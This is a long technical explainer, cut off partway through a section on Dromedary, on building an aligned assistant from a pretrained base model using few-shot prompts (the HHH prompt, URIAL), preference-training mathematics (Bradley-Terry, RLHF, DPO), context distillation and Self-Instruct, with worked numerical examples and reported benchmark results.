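# Building an aligned assistant from a pretrained base model by few-shot prompting and fine-tuning

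## What a base model lacks and what the pipeline must supply

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in existing text, across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Chatbots are base models that developers have trained further. This post-training usually relies on answers that people wrote, people's judgments of which of two answers is better, or the output of an existing chatbot, and it produces an instruction-tuned model. Since 2021, a smaller line of research has tried to do without most of this data. Researchers show the base model a few worked examples, have it write answers and judge which of two is better, and then train it on the results.

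### One request, two kinds of model

A base model's raw output shows how much the pipeline must supply. *How language models are trained* (2026), an online explainer from the University of New Mexico, gave the prompt "List three causes of World War I." to Ministral-3-8B-Base, a small open model from Mistral. Instead of listing causes, the model produced what looked like a page from a homework-help website, with user names, ID numbers and timestamps from 2013. On other prompts, it repeated variations of the same question.

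Larger models do it too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continued with George W. Bush, but then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave the dates of both terms and stopped.

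The older comparison between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-tuned version of it, is more instructive because the failures differ from prompt to prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3, when asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, produced three more story assignments. It responded to a question about a piece of code with four multiple-choice options and picked none. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote both sides of a dialogue, inventing the next question and answering that too. InstructGPT wrote the frog story and explained the code, though not quite correctly. It also offered several theories about why people might need to eat socks, so the training had fixed the format but InstructGPT still accepted the false premise.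 The researchers chose the prompts to show such contrasts, but they did not select among the outputs.

GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time, so it had the ability, but it did not reliably treat the text as a request, write as only one party, or stop after answering. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. This training took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

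A prompt can supply some of what is missing. In few-shot prompting, the user writes several worked examples in a fixed pattern, such as a question, a label and an answer, then adds a new question and the label. The model's likeliest continuation is now an answer. According to *Lecture 12* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book, researchers have long tested base models this way, with three to eight or more examples: five for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and eight for the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The user still has to cut the output off, since the model is likely to continue the pattern with another question. The examples also close only part of the gap. The contractors who rated answers for Ouyang and colleagues preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt in 71%.

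### Five steps and how each can fail

Pipelines that start from a base model differ a good deal in detail, but they have the same skeleton.

1. Collect prompts. If these are too easy or too alike, the later steps have little to work with.
2. Produce responses, usually two or more for each prompt. The base model may loop, drift into a new question or copy the examples.
3. Judge pairs. The judge, meaning the model that decides which response is better, may go by position or length instead of quality.
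4. Fine-tune on the results. The model may fit the training data and behave no differently on new prompts, or it may collapse into degenerate output such as endless repetition.
5. Evaluate. A broken grader or an ill-chosen test can hide a failure or manufacture a success.

*Constitutional AI from Base Models*, a blog report on about 300 training runs with the small model Llama-3.2-3B, describes three ordinary mishaps. The first test prompts were so blunt that the model refused them before any safety training, which left no improvement to measure. The grading model returned formatting tokens instead of grades until the experimenter fixed its input. Finally, the preference training used only 42 pairs. The model learned to tell the better response from the worse in 80 to 100% of cases, but the share of attack prompts that succeeded fell only from 88.75% to 87.92%.

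### Learning from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simpler form of training. It keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but trains on prompts followed by good responses. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a request to explain photosynthesis in simple terms, paired with a clear explanation. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors supplied the data, and the SFT set had about 13,000 prompts. A pipeline without such a workforce can instead use responses that the base model wrote under a few-shot prompt. After training on them, the model answers in the same manner without examples in its prompt. SFT can also serve as a warm start that prepares the model for training on preferences.

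SFT raises the probability of particular responses token by token. It doesn't teach the model which of two decent responses is better, or what to avoid. Preference training works on whole responses and includes negative examples, which Lambert considers its main advantage.

### Learning from preferences: the mathematics

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, with the better one labeled the winner, $y_w$, and the other the loser, $y_l$. Even human labels are noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

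To generalise from pairs to new responses, developers train a preference model, also called a reward model. They take a language model, often the one that has been through SFT, and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number, the score $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives it from the assumption that every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Setting each strength to $e^{r}$, so that scores can take any value, gives

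$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the pairs, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

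Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, A with a score of 1.5 and B with a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ that a judge picks A. The loss is 0.31 if the label is A and 1.31 if it is B. When the label is B, training pulls the two scores together.

The next stage trains the language model itself to produce responses with high scores. Reinforcement learning does this by sampling responses, scoring them and making the high scorers more probable. If the labels came from people the whole procedure goes by the name RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback; with labels from a model it is RLAIF. The objective is

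$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the dataset $D$ and responses from that model. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses from the model being trained. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it is penalized.

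*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for using the penalty despite its drawback. The preference model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model can end up producing only a single high-scoring answer.

Suppose the frozen model in the example gives A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Leaving the model unchanged gives an average score of 0.70 with no penalty. Always answering A gives a score of 1.5 minus a penalty of 0.80, which is also 0.70. The objective is highest, at 0.91, when the probability of A is about 0.65. If $\beta$ were 0.1, the optimal model would answer A more than 99.9% of the time.

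Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate preference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known solution of the objective above: the best model is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turned around, this expresses the score through the model's own probabilities, as $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for one prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model directly:

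$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbols keep their meaning, except that $D$ is now the set of preference pairs. Before training, both ratios are 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss on a pair is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. If A's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.65 and B's falls from 0.8 to 0.35, the bracket after $\sigma$ becomes $0.5 \times (\log 3.24 - \log 0.44)$, or about 1. This matches the score difference that the preference model assigned, and the loss for a pair that A wins is again 0.31.

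If 73 of 100 judges choose A, the average loss over their votes is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.73. If the dataset records only that A won, the loss keeps falling as that probability rises, so training pushes it towards 1. This is a reason to store an uncertain verdict as a soft label, a probability such as 0.73, instead of recording only the winner.

A raw base model is an awkward choice of reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, because the penalty for departing from it then holds the new model close to one that continues a page of homework questions instead of answering them. Rafailov and colleagues use the model after SFT, and where none exists they make one by training on the preferred responses.

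### Reasons to leave the instruction-tuned model out

All this is easier with an instruction-tuned model to write and judge the responses, and most people use one. Open Character Training, a 2025 method by Maiya and colleagues, is typical. According to the replication report *open character training*, it starts with an instruction-tuned model and trains it towards 11 personas, each with its own constitution (a written list of principles).

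Thinking Machines objected to this habit in a call for community projects using *Tinker*, its service for training models. The first research project listed is to replicate Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of revising and judging responses by a constitution, from a base model. The company argues that when an instruction-tuned model generates the data, the effect of the constitution is hard to separate from that of the model interpreting it. A model that has already learned to refuse dangerous requests may produce similar "harmless" revisions whatever principle it is given. Thinking Machines therefore asked for a comparison of pipelines with and without instruction-tuned models. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a base model also has its own interpretation of the principles, learned from the web.

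Cost is a weak reason to use a base model as the judge, because an instruction-tuned judge saves just as much by replacing human labelers. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar or more as of 2026, and that of a label from a strong AI model at less than a cent. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons cost at least $100,000 with human labelers and less than $1,000 with a model.

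Commercial providers commonly forbid customers to train competing models on a chatbot's output, so a team that wants to give its model away may prefer data without this restriction. The base model's licence still applies whichever data the team uses.

Starting from a base model also helps test where assistant behaviour comes from. The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use. Lambert thinks this is wrong as a general account, since reinforcement learning on mathematics now produces long chains of reasoning and better scores on hard tests. He thinks the related view, that post-training draws out what the base model already contains, still holds for lighter recipes. The pipelines here are light, and turning a base model into a decent assistant on its own data is about as direct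 a test of that view as possible. Starting from an instruction-tuned model would spoil the test, because that model has already been trained to act as an assistant.

### Strict and mixed pipelines

How much such a result proves depends on what else went into the pipeline. In a strict pipeline, the base model or models derived from it produce every response and preference label used in training, and people contribute only prompts, few-shot examples and principles. A mixed pipeline also trains on some human answers or labels, or uses an outside model to write or judge responses. A strict pipeline can still use an outside model to grade the finished assistant, but it becomes mixed if the developers use those grades to choose what to train on or which version to keep.

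A small difference can separate a strict pipeline from a mixed one. *Constitutional AI from Base Models* set out to avoid contamination from instruction tuning, but its pipeline began with SFT on six human-written responses, which makes it mixed. It would have stayed strict if those responses had been used in a few-shot prompt instead. The base model itself may also be contaminated by midtraining, a late stage of training on selected text with the same next-token objective as pretraining. Midtraining is closely related to training on instruction data, and Lambert counts it among the post-training techniques. According to *Lecture 1* of the course, it makes base models more flexible.

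Strictness also has a drawback in step four, because repeated training on a model's own output can narrow its range and amplify small mistakes. Lambert associates this problem mostly with unfiltered, repetitive text from a single model, and lists the remedies as human data, a variety of teacher models, removal of duplicates and strong quality filters. A strict pipeline excludes the first two.

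## Prompting alone: Anthropic's 14 conversations and URIAL's three examples

The easiest way to turn a base model into an assistant is to write a good prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic tried this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, as a baseline for more elaborate methods. They wanted an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless (HHH), meaning that it makes a real attempt at the task, gives accurate information, admits uncertainty and politely declines to aid dangerous acts.

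### Fourteen invented conversations

Two of the researchers wrote the HHH prompt, which consists of 14 fictional conversations between a human and an AI assistant, about 4,600 words long. They wrote it ad hoc, before they had any evaluations, and did not optimise it. The assistant is polite, helpful and accurate throughout. In one conversation, the human asks about Bangladesh's general election of June 1996, and the assistant recommends Google or Wikipedia because its memory is hazy. The human has no internet access, so the assistant offers what it remembers and asks the human to double-check. None of the 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation.

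Every turn in the prompt begins with "Human:" or "Assistant:". The user's message goes at the end as a new "Human:" turn, followed by the label "Assistant:", and the model writes the reply from there. After the reply, the model continues the pattern by writing "Human:". The software cuts the output there, using the label as a stop sequence, which a raw base model otherwise lacks.

Askell and colleagues tested the prompt on seven base models of their own, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They wrote about 200 comparisons, some 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a mixed category. Each comparison has a query and two responses, one of them better. In one, the user asks what kind of knife could decapitate someone, and the choice is between a refusal and a recommendation of a machete. The model writes nothing in this test. The researchers score each response $a$ to a query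 $q$ by

$$I(a,q) = \log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)}$$

where $P(a \mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives the response after the query, and $P(a)$ is its probability without the query. Raw probabilities would favour short responses, since each extra token multiplies in another factor below 1. Suppose a long response has a log-probability of −40 after the query and −60 without it, while a short one has −15 and −25. The long response wins by 20 to 10, although it is far less probable in absolute terms.

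Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt. The prompt raised accuracy further, and its benefit grew with model size. It also helped on harmlessness, which the 14 conversations do not demonstrate. Presumably a large base model was trained on enough text about polite, careful people to predict how such a character would respond to the question about the knife.

This result is encouraging, but the test is lenient. The people who wrote the prompt also wrote many of the comparisons, and picking the better of two responses is easier than writing one. The models scored best on honesty, which the researchers found ironic because the same models made things up in conversation.

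The prompt helped somewhat on two outside tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed so that larger models do worse, the prompt's content slightly improved the largest models' scores. Askell and colleagues also had models continue 1,000 sentence openings and scored the results with an automatic toxicity detector. Toxicity rose with model size when the models had no prompt. Adding the prompt reduced toxicity, and on openings that were already toxic, it did so more for larger models.

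Contractors then made about 6,000 comparisons between models in live conversation. The 52-billion-parameter model with the prompt beat the 200-million-parameter one 84% of the time. A short prompt with only one conversation won 47% of comparisons against the full prompt at 52 billion parameters, and 44% at 13 billion. The other 13 conversations therefore made a difference of only a few percentage points with these contractors, who had little training and an incentive to finish quickly. The researchers left out a version with no prompt because it would have been unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or to stop.

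The prompt can also reduce a model's abilities, a loss the researchers call an alignment tax. On two sets of Python programming problems, which they gave to models with extra training on code, the prompt made small models clearly worse but improved the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. On Lambada, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, with no clear dependence on model size. Changing the formatting of the passages affected these scores much more than the prompt did.

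### Context distillation

The HHH prompt filled about 6,700 tokens of the models' 8,192-token context window, which left little room for the user. Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would free that space, but the model may overfit to such a small dataset, and fine-tuning also teaches it something different from what prompting does.

Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference between prompting and fine-tuning with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns to count confidently once a sequence is under way, but not to begin with 64. Fine-tuning on a text $C$ makes $C$ itself more probable, whereas prompting with $C$ uses $P(X \mid C)$, the probability of further text $X$ given $C$. Similarly, fine-tuning on the 14 conversations teaches the model to write the one about Bangladesh again instead of treating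 the user's request as the start of a fifteenth.

Context distillation instead trains the model without the prompt to make the predictions that it makes with the prompt. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model, which stays frozen, and $p_\theta$ is the copy in training. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each next token, so the logarithm of the ratio splits into a sum over positions:

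$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\sum_t \sum_v p_0(v \mid C, x_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_0(v \mid C, x_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t})}$$

The inner sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. Strictly, the two formulas agree only if $X$ is sampled from the prompted model. Askell and colleagues take $X$ from existing text, so they don't have to generate any. The loss is zero when, at every position in that text, the copy without the prompt gives the same next-token probabilities as the original with the prompt.

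A toy vocabulary of three tokens shows what happens at one position, just after a user's request.

| Next token | Original, no prompt | Original with prompt (target) | Copy, partly trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" (begins an answer) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| "Also" (begins another question) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| "Posted" (begins a web page's footer) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The copy starts out identical to the original without the prompt. Its loss is $0.7\log(0.7/0.2) + 0.2\log(0.2/0.7) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.1)$, or about 0.63. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's raw score (the number that the model turns into a probability) is the copy's probability minus the target, which is −0.5 for "Sure", +0.5 for "Also" and 0 for "Posted". Training therefore raises "Sure", lowers "Also" and at first leaves "Posted" unchanged. In the partly trained copy, the loss has fallen to 0.15. The probability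 of "Sure" settles at 0.7, whereas it would keep rising towards 1 if the training data were a text in which "Sure" always came next.

The real vocabulary had 65,536 tokens, too many to store a probability for each one at every position. Askell and colleagues kept the 50 highest log-probabilities and combined all other tokens into one category, so the loss compares 51 numbers. In the toy case, keeping only the top token would give a target of 0.7 for "Sure" and 0.3 for everything else. A copy with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 would then have a loss of zero, although its true divergence from the target is 0.07. With the top 50 tokens stored, the loss can miss this kind of error only among the improbable tokens outside the top 50.

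Half the text was ordinary pretraining data, and half was questions and answers from Stack Exchange, with the label "Assistant:" before each answer. The researchers put the HHH prompt and a new "Human:" label before each piece of text and ran it through the 52-billion-parameter model. They then trained models of all sizes on that model's probabilities, so the small ones learned from a much larger model. Every training target came from a base model, although people had written the text.

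Distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many but not all of the evaluations, and it reduced toxicity by a similar amount. It also beat fine-tuning on the prompt's text in the HHH comparisons, but that advantage shrank considerably when the researchers gave the models two short conversations at test time. The counting example suggests that this happened because a fine-tuned model can continue a dialogue that has already begun. Contractors chose the distilled models over the prompted ones in 46% of comparisons, which the researchers treat as weak evidence that distillation loses something.

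### URIAL and the superficial alignment hypothesis

If one conversation gets most of the effect of 14, the base model must already contain most of what an assistant needs. This is the superficial alignment hypothesis from *LIMA*, which holds that tuning mainly teaches format. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested it by measuring how often a base model and its tuned version would choose different tokens.

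They gave each query to a tuned model, Llama-2-7b-chat, which wrote an answer by always choosing its most likely next token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the query and the answer so far, and checked where the tuned model's next token ranked in the base model's predictions. Across 1,000 queries, that token ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. They call the positions where it ranked below third "shifted". In the three model pairs they compared, 5 to 8% of positions were shifted.

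The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", or "cannot" at the start of a refusal. The two models mostly agreed on names, dates and other facts. The differences were largest in the first few tokens and shrank as the answer went on. Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches a model the language style of an assistant, and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

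The measurement is sound, but it favors the base model, which always saw the tuned model's preceding words. On its own, the base model might never have started an answer. In a 250-token response, the averages imply about 56 places where the base model's first choice would have differed from the tuned model's token, including about 20 where that token was not among the base model's top three. One such difference at the beginning can turn an answer into another question. A word like "cannot" is also stylistic only in a loose sense, since it determines whether the user gets help.

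Style can affect accuracy too. In an example from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), the opening words "To find" shifted a base model from answering directly towards working in steps. According to that paper, this structure helps tuned models reach correct answers more consistently.

Lin and colleagues next tested how well a prompt alone could align a base model. Their method, URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment), puts the same text before every query. A preamble describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant that gives well-structured answers and may decline controversial topics. Three examples follow. In the first, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines with sympathy and advice. In the second, the assistant plays a detective who must get a confession without violating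 the suspect's rights, and in the third it lists types of renewable energy. The answers are chatty. Each opens with a greeting, and the two longer ones include a numbered list and an offer of further help. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long, less than a sixth the length of the HHH prompt.

URIAL's researchers restyled the example answers after noticing that people liked the structure and tone of ChatGPT's, and they adapted the preamble from Llama 2's chat version. A pipeline built on URIAL can still count as strict because people wrote the examples, but the assistant's manner comes from existing assistants.

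For the evaluation, GPT-4 graded answers to 800 ordinary requests for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded answers to 200 malicious ones for safety. The averages, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Base model | Template without examples | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
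| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Llama 2 7B scored 3.18 with examples in a plain style and 3.72 with examples chosen for each query from a database of 800,000, both well below its score with URIAL's three fixed examples. A different set of three URIAL examples worked just as well on Mistral 7B (4.64).

These scores rise with engagement and depth, which the restyled examples demonstrate. When people compared 100 pairs of answers, they mostly saw no difference. For Mistral 7B, they preferred URIAL in 20% of cases and the tuned model in 9%, and called the other 71% ties. It is therefore fairer to call URIAL "about as good" as the tuned model than "better". Lin and colleagues also say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

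Earlier that year, *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) had reported a similar jump with retrieved examples. The base version of Llama 2 13B beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 11.4% of comparisons without examples and in 78.4% with about nine. Random examples from the same collection gave 62.9%, so relevance helped, but most of the gain came from having examples at all. GPT-3.5 had written all the answers in the collection, so the experiment doesn't show what a base model can do without help from an existing assistant.

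### The gap that more examples did not close

Even with a few-shot prompt, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT in 71 ± 4% of comparisons. To find that prompt, two researchers each spent an hour working with GPT-3 and submitted their two best attempts, and the team used the one whose outputs scored highest with the preference model. Ouyang and colleagues warn that the test requests probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for InstructGPT models. Even so, the prompt brought GPT-3 about level with versions that the team had fine-tuned on roughly a million examples from public collections of language tasks.

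Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, put URIAL itself to a harder test. They used MT-Bench, in which each problem has a request and a follow-up and GPT-4 grades both answers from 1 to 10. A selection of their results:

| Base model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: tuned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
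| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL matched the tuned version on first answers only for Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the prompted model's score hardly changed, while the tuned version's rose by 1.6 points. URIAL's early success was therefore partly due to how weak the tuned models of 2023 were.

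Adding more examples did not close the gap either. Zhao and colleagues added high-quality examples from SkillMix, a dataset made with GPT-4, up to the limit of the models' context. Scores for first answers rose until there were 10 to 30 examples, then levelled off. Choosing examples by search worked better than adding them at random. They tried 100 candidates as a fourth example on Llama 3.1 8B, kept the best, and repeated this twice. The score rose from 6.95 to 7.61 with one added example and to 7.81 with three. The tuned version scored 8.27. The search used MT-Bench's own questions, so some of the gain may not carry over to other questions.

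Part of URIAL's effect came from Lin and colleagues' decoding settings, which always picked the most likely next token and penalised repetition. With those settings, the base model Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 with no examples, compared with 7.00 under URIAL. Removing the preamble's rules made no clear difference. When Zhao and colleagues sampled from the full distribution instead, the base model's responses got worse even with URIAL, while the tuned model's quality stayed steady. This drop matters for collecting preference pairs, because random sampling is the usual way to get two different responses.

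For first answers, prompting with few examples was competitive with fine-tuning on the same data. On Mistral 7B v0.2, the two were nearly equal up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning kept improving. On Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt. Fine-tuned models handled follow-ups better throughout, even though the training examples contained none.

### What later work leaves of the hypothesis

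The hypothesis is hard to refute if "knowledge" and "format" are left vague. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) separates the two by sorting models' errors on mathematics and multi-step questions. Fine-tuning corrected style and formatting within about 100 examples, which fits the hypothesis well. The hypothesis fits later training poorly, because reasoning kept improving with more data, roughly as a power law, and fine-tuned models could also learn facts from after pretraining ended.

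Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the vague terms with a length in bits. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it can use the model. A prompt, a set of fine-tuning examples and a change to the weights all count towards the program's length, so their sizes can be compared directly. Stated this way, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program without the model but only a short one with it. URIAL's prompt would be a very short program, about 4 kilobytes of plain text.

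The shortest program can't be computed, so the researchers looked for short programs that work, which gives an upper bound on its length. They tested the recent open models SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 on mathematics, translation and instruction following. Some programs of only 151 kilobytes gave strong performance. But getting the best performance out of a purely pretrained model typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude. These results partly support both camps, because pretraining first puts strong performance within reach, but a few pages of prompt may be far too short to bring all of it out.

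### Faults in use

A prompt takes up context on every request. URIAL's prompt is fixed, so a server can process it once and reuse the result. With Han's method, the server has to process new examples for each query.

Runaway dialogue is a more awkward problem because it can also distort an evaluation. In Anthropic's toxicity tests, models finished the sentence and then wrote the human's reply, typically thanks and praise. This extra text lowered the toxicity score more than the HHH prompt itself did, so the researchers had to block the "Human:" label to measure toxicity fairly. Han cut off the output wherever the model began a new "Question:".

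Replacing plain labels with a chatbot's special formatting tokens does not always help. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when its input contained these tokens, so the experimenters had to switch to plain text.

Prompted models also get worse over several turns, though Lin and colleagues show a pleasant four-turn exchange about a Bloody Mary. When Zhao and colleagues added single-turn examples, follow-up scores on MT-Bench fell, eventually below those of the base model with no examples. Giving each URIAL example a second turn raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. The best mixture of one- and two-turn examples reached 6.71, a full point below the tuned version.

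Finally, the model copies whatever the examples have in common, whether or not it suits the request. Zhao and colleagues paired the questions in the URIAL prompt with answers from unrelated kinds of task. First-answer scores were about 4, compared with more than 6 when the prompt had no examples. Han found that Llama 2 sometimes refused and sometimes complied when a user asked for a brutal insult with swearing. The retrieved examples included both refusals and ordinary compliance.

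Newer base models still have this problem. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the base models behind OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were unstable when asked directly, and gave them three examples. They prepared two versions of the prompt because the examples have their own formatting patterns.

Askell and colleagues raised a deeper form of the same worry. They wanted an assistant to be honest about its own abilities, but a prompt may only teach it to imitate a character that seems honest. Two people wrote the assistant in the Bangladesh conversation to have a hazy memory. A base model that continues in the same style may claim a hazy memory of facts it can recall well, or offer to book a flight when it has no way to do so.

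## Dromedary: a base model writes its own training data from 16 principles

Fine-tuning a base model on answers it wrote under a few-shot prompt requires thousands of requests for it to answer. In 2022, researchers began having the base model write the requests too.

### Self-Instruct

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with an instruction and one worked instance. They showed GPT-3 a numbered list of eight instructions, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones. Six of the eight came from the human-written tasks, and the other two came from GPT-3's earlier output, which added variety.

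GPT-3 then wrote an input and an output for each instruction. An instruction to sort a list, for example, needs a list and the sorted result. Writing the input first worked for most tasks but not for classification. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 wrote mostly correct sentences, so nearly every example had the same label. Wang and colleagues therefore used another few-shot prompt to pick out the classification tasks. For these, GPT-3 listed the possible labels first, then wrote an input to fit each one.

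A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one was below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If that series has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the usual form of the score is $2L/(m+n)$. If the pool contains "Sort the given list ascendingly", the filter rejects "Sort the given list descendingly", which shares four words with it and scores 8/10. "Sort the given list in descending order" scores 8/12, or 0.67, and passes. The filter compares wording, so the same task can enter twice in different words. Other rules removed instructions about images, outputs that repeated the input, and identical inputs with conflicting outputs.

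The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances and cost about $600. One of the researchers checked 200 of the instructions, each with one instance. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases and the input suited the instruction in 79%, but the output was correct in only 58%. Altogether, 46% had at least one fault.

Fine-tuning on this data nevertheless raised GPT-3's score on 119 unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT. The score is again ROUGE-L, here out of 100, which compares the model's answer with a reference answer. Wang and colleagues point out that most faulty instances still had the right format or were partly correct. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 scored badly because it wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop, and training on even a wrong answer in the right format can help correct that.

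The errors still did some harm. On 252 practical requests, the gains almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions, but replacing GPT-3's outputs with those of a later InstructGPT improved the result by 10%. Alpaca, a 2023 chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA, was likewise trained on answers written by text-davinci-003. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead used human-written web documents as the answers and had a model write an instruction for each. This avoids model-written answers, but the model that wrote the instructions had already been fine-tuned on seed data.

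### Requests by topic

In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried to get better answers from the base model itself, LLaMA-65B, by showing it a list of rules. They named the resulting assistant Dromedary.

Self-Instruct supplied 267,597 requests. For another 99,121, the researchers listed 20 types of question that a model without live information can't answer or may get wrong, such as questions about future events or legal advice. LLaMA first proposed ten topics for a given type, each a noun phrase of up to three words. After removing duplicates, the researchers put 20 topics with their types into a second prompt as hints, and LLaMA wrote 20 requests. The topics steer the model away from the subjects it would otherwise write about most, and the types produce requests for which the right response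 may be to say that it doesn't know.

### Sixteen rules and five demonstrations

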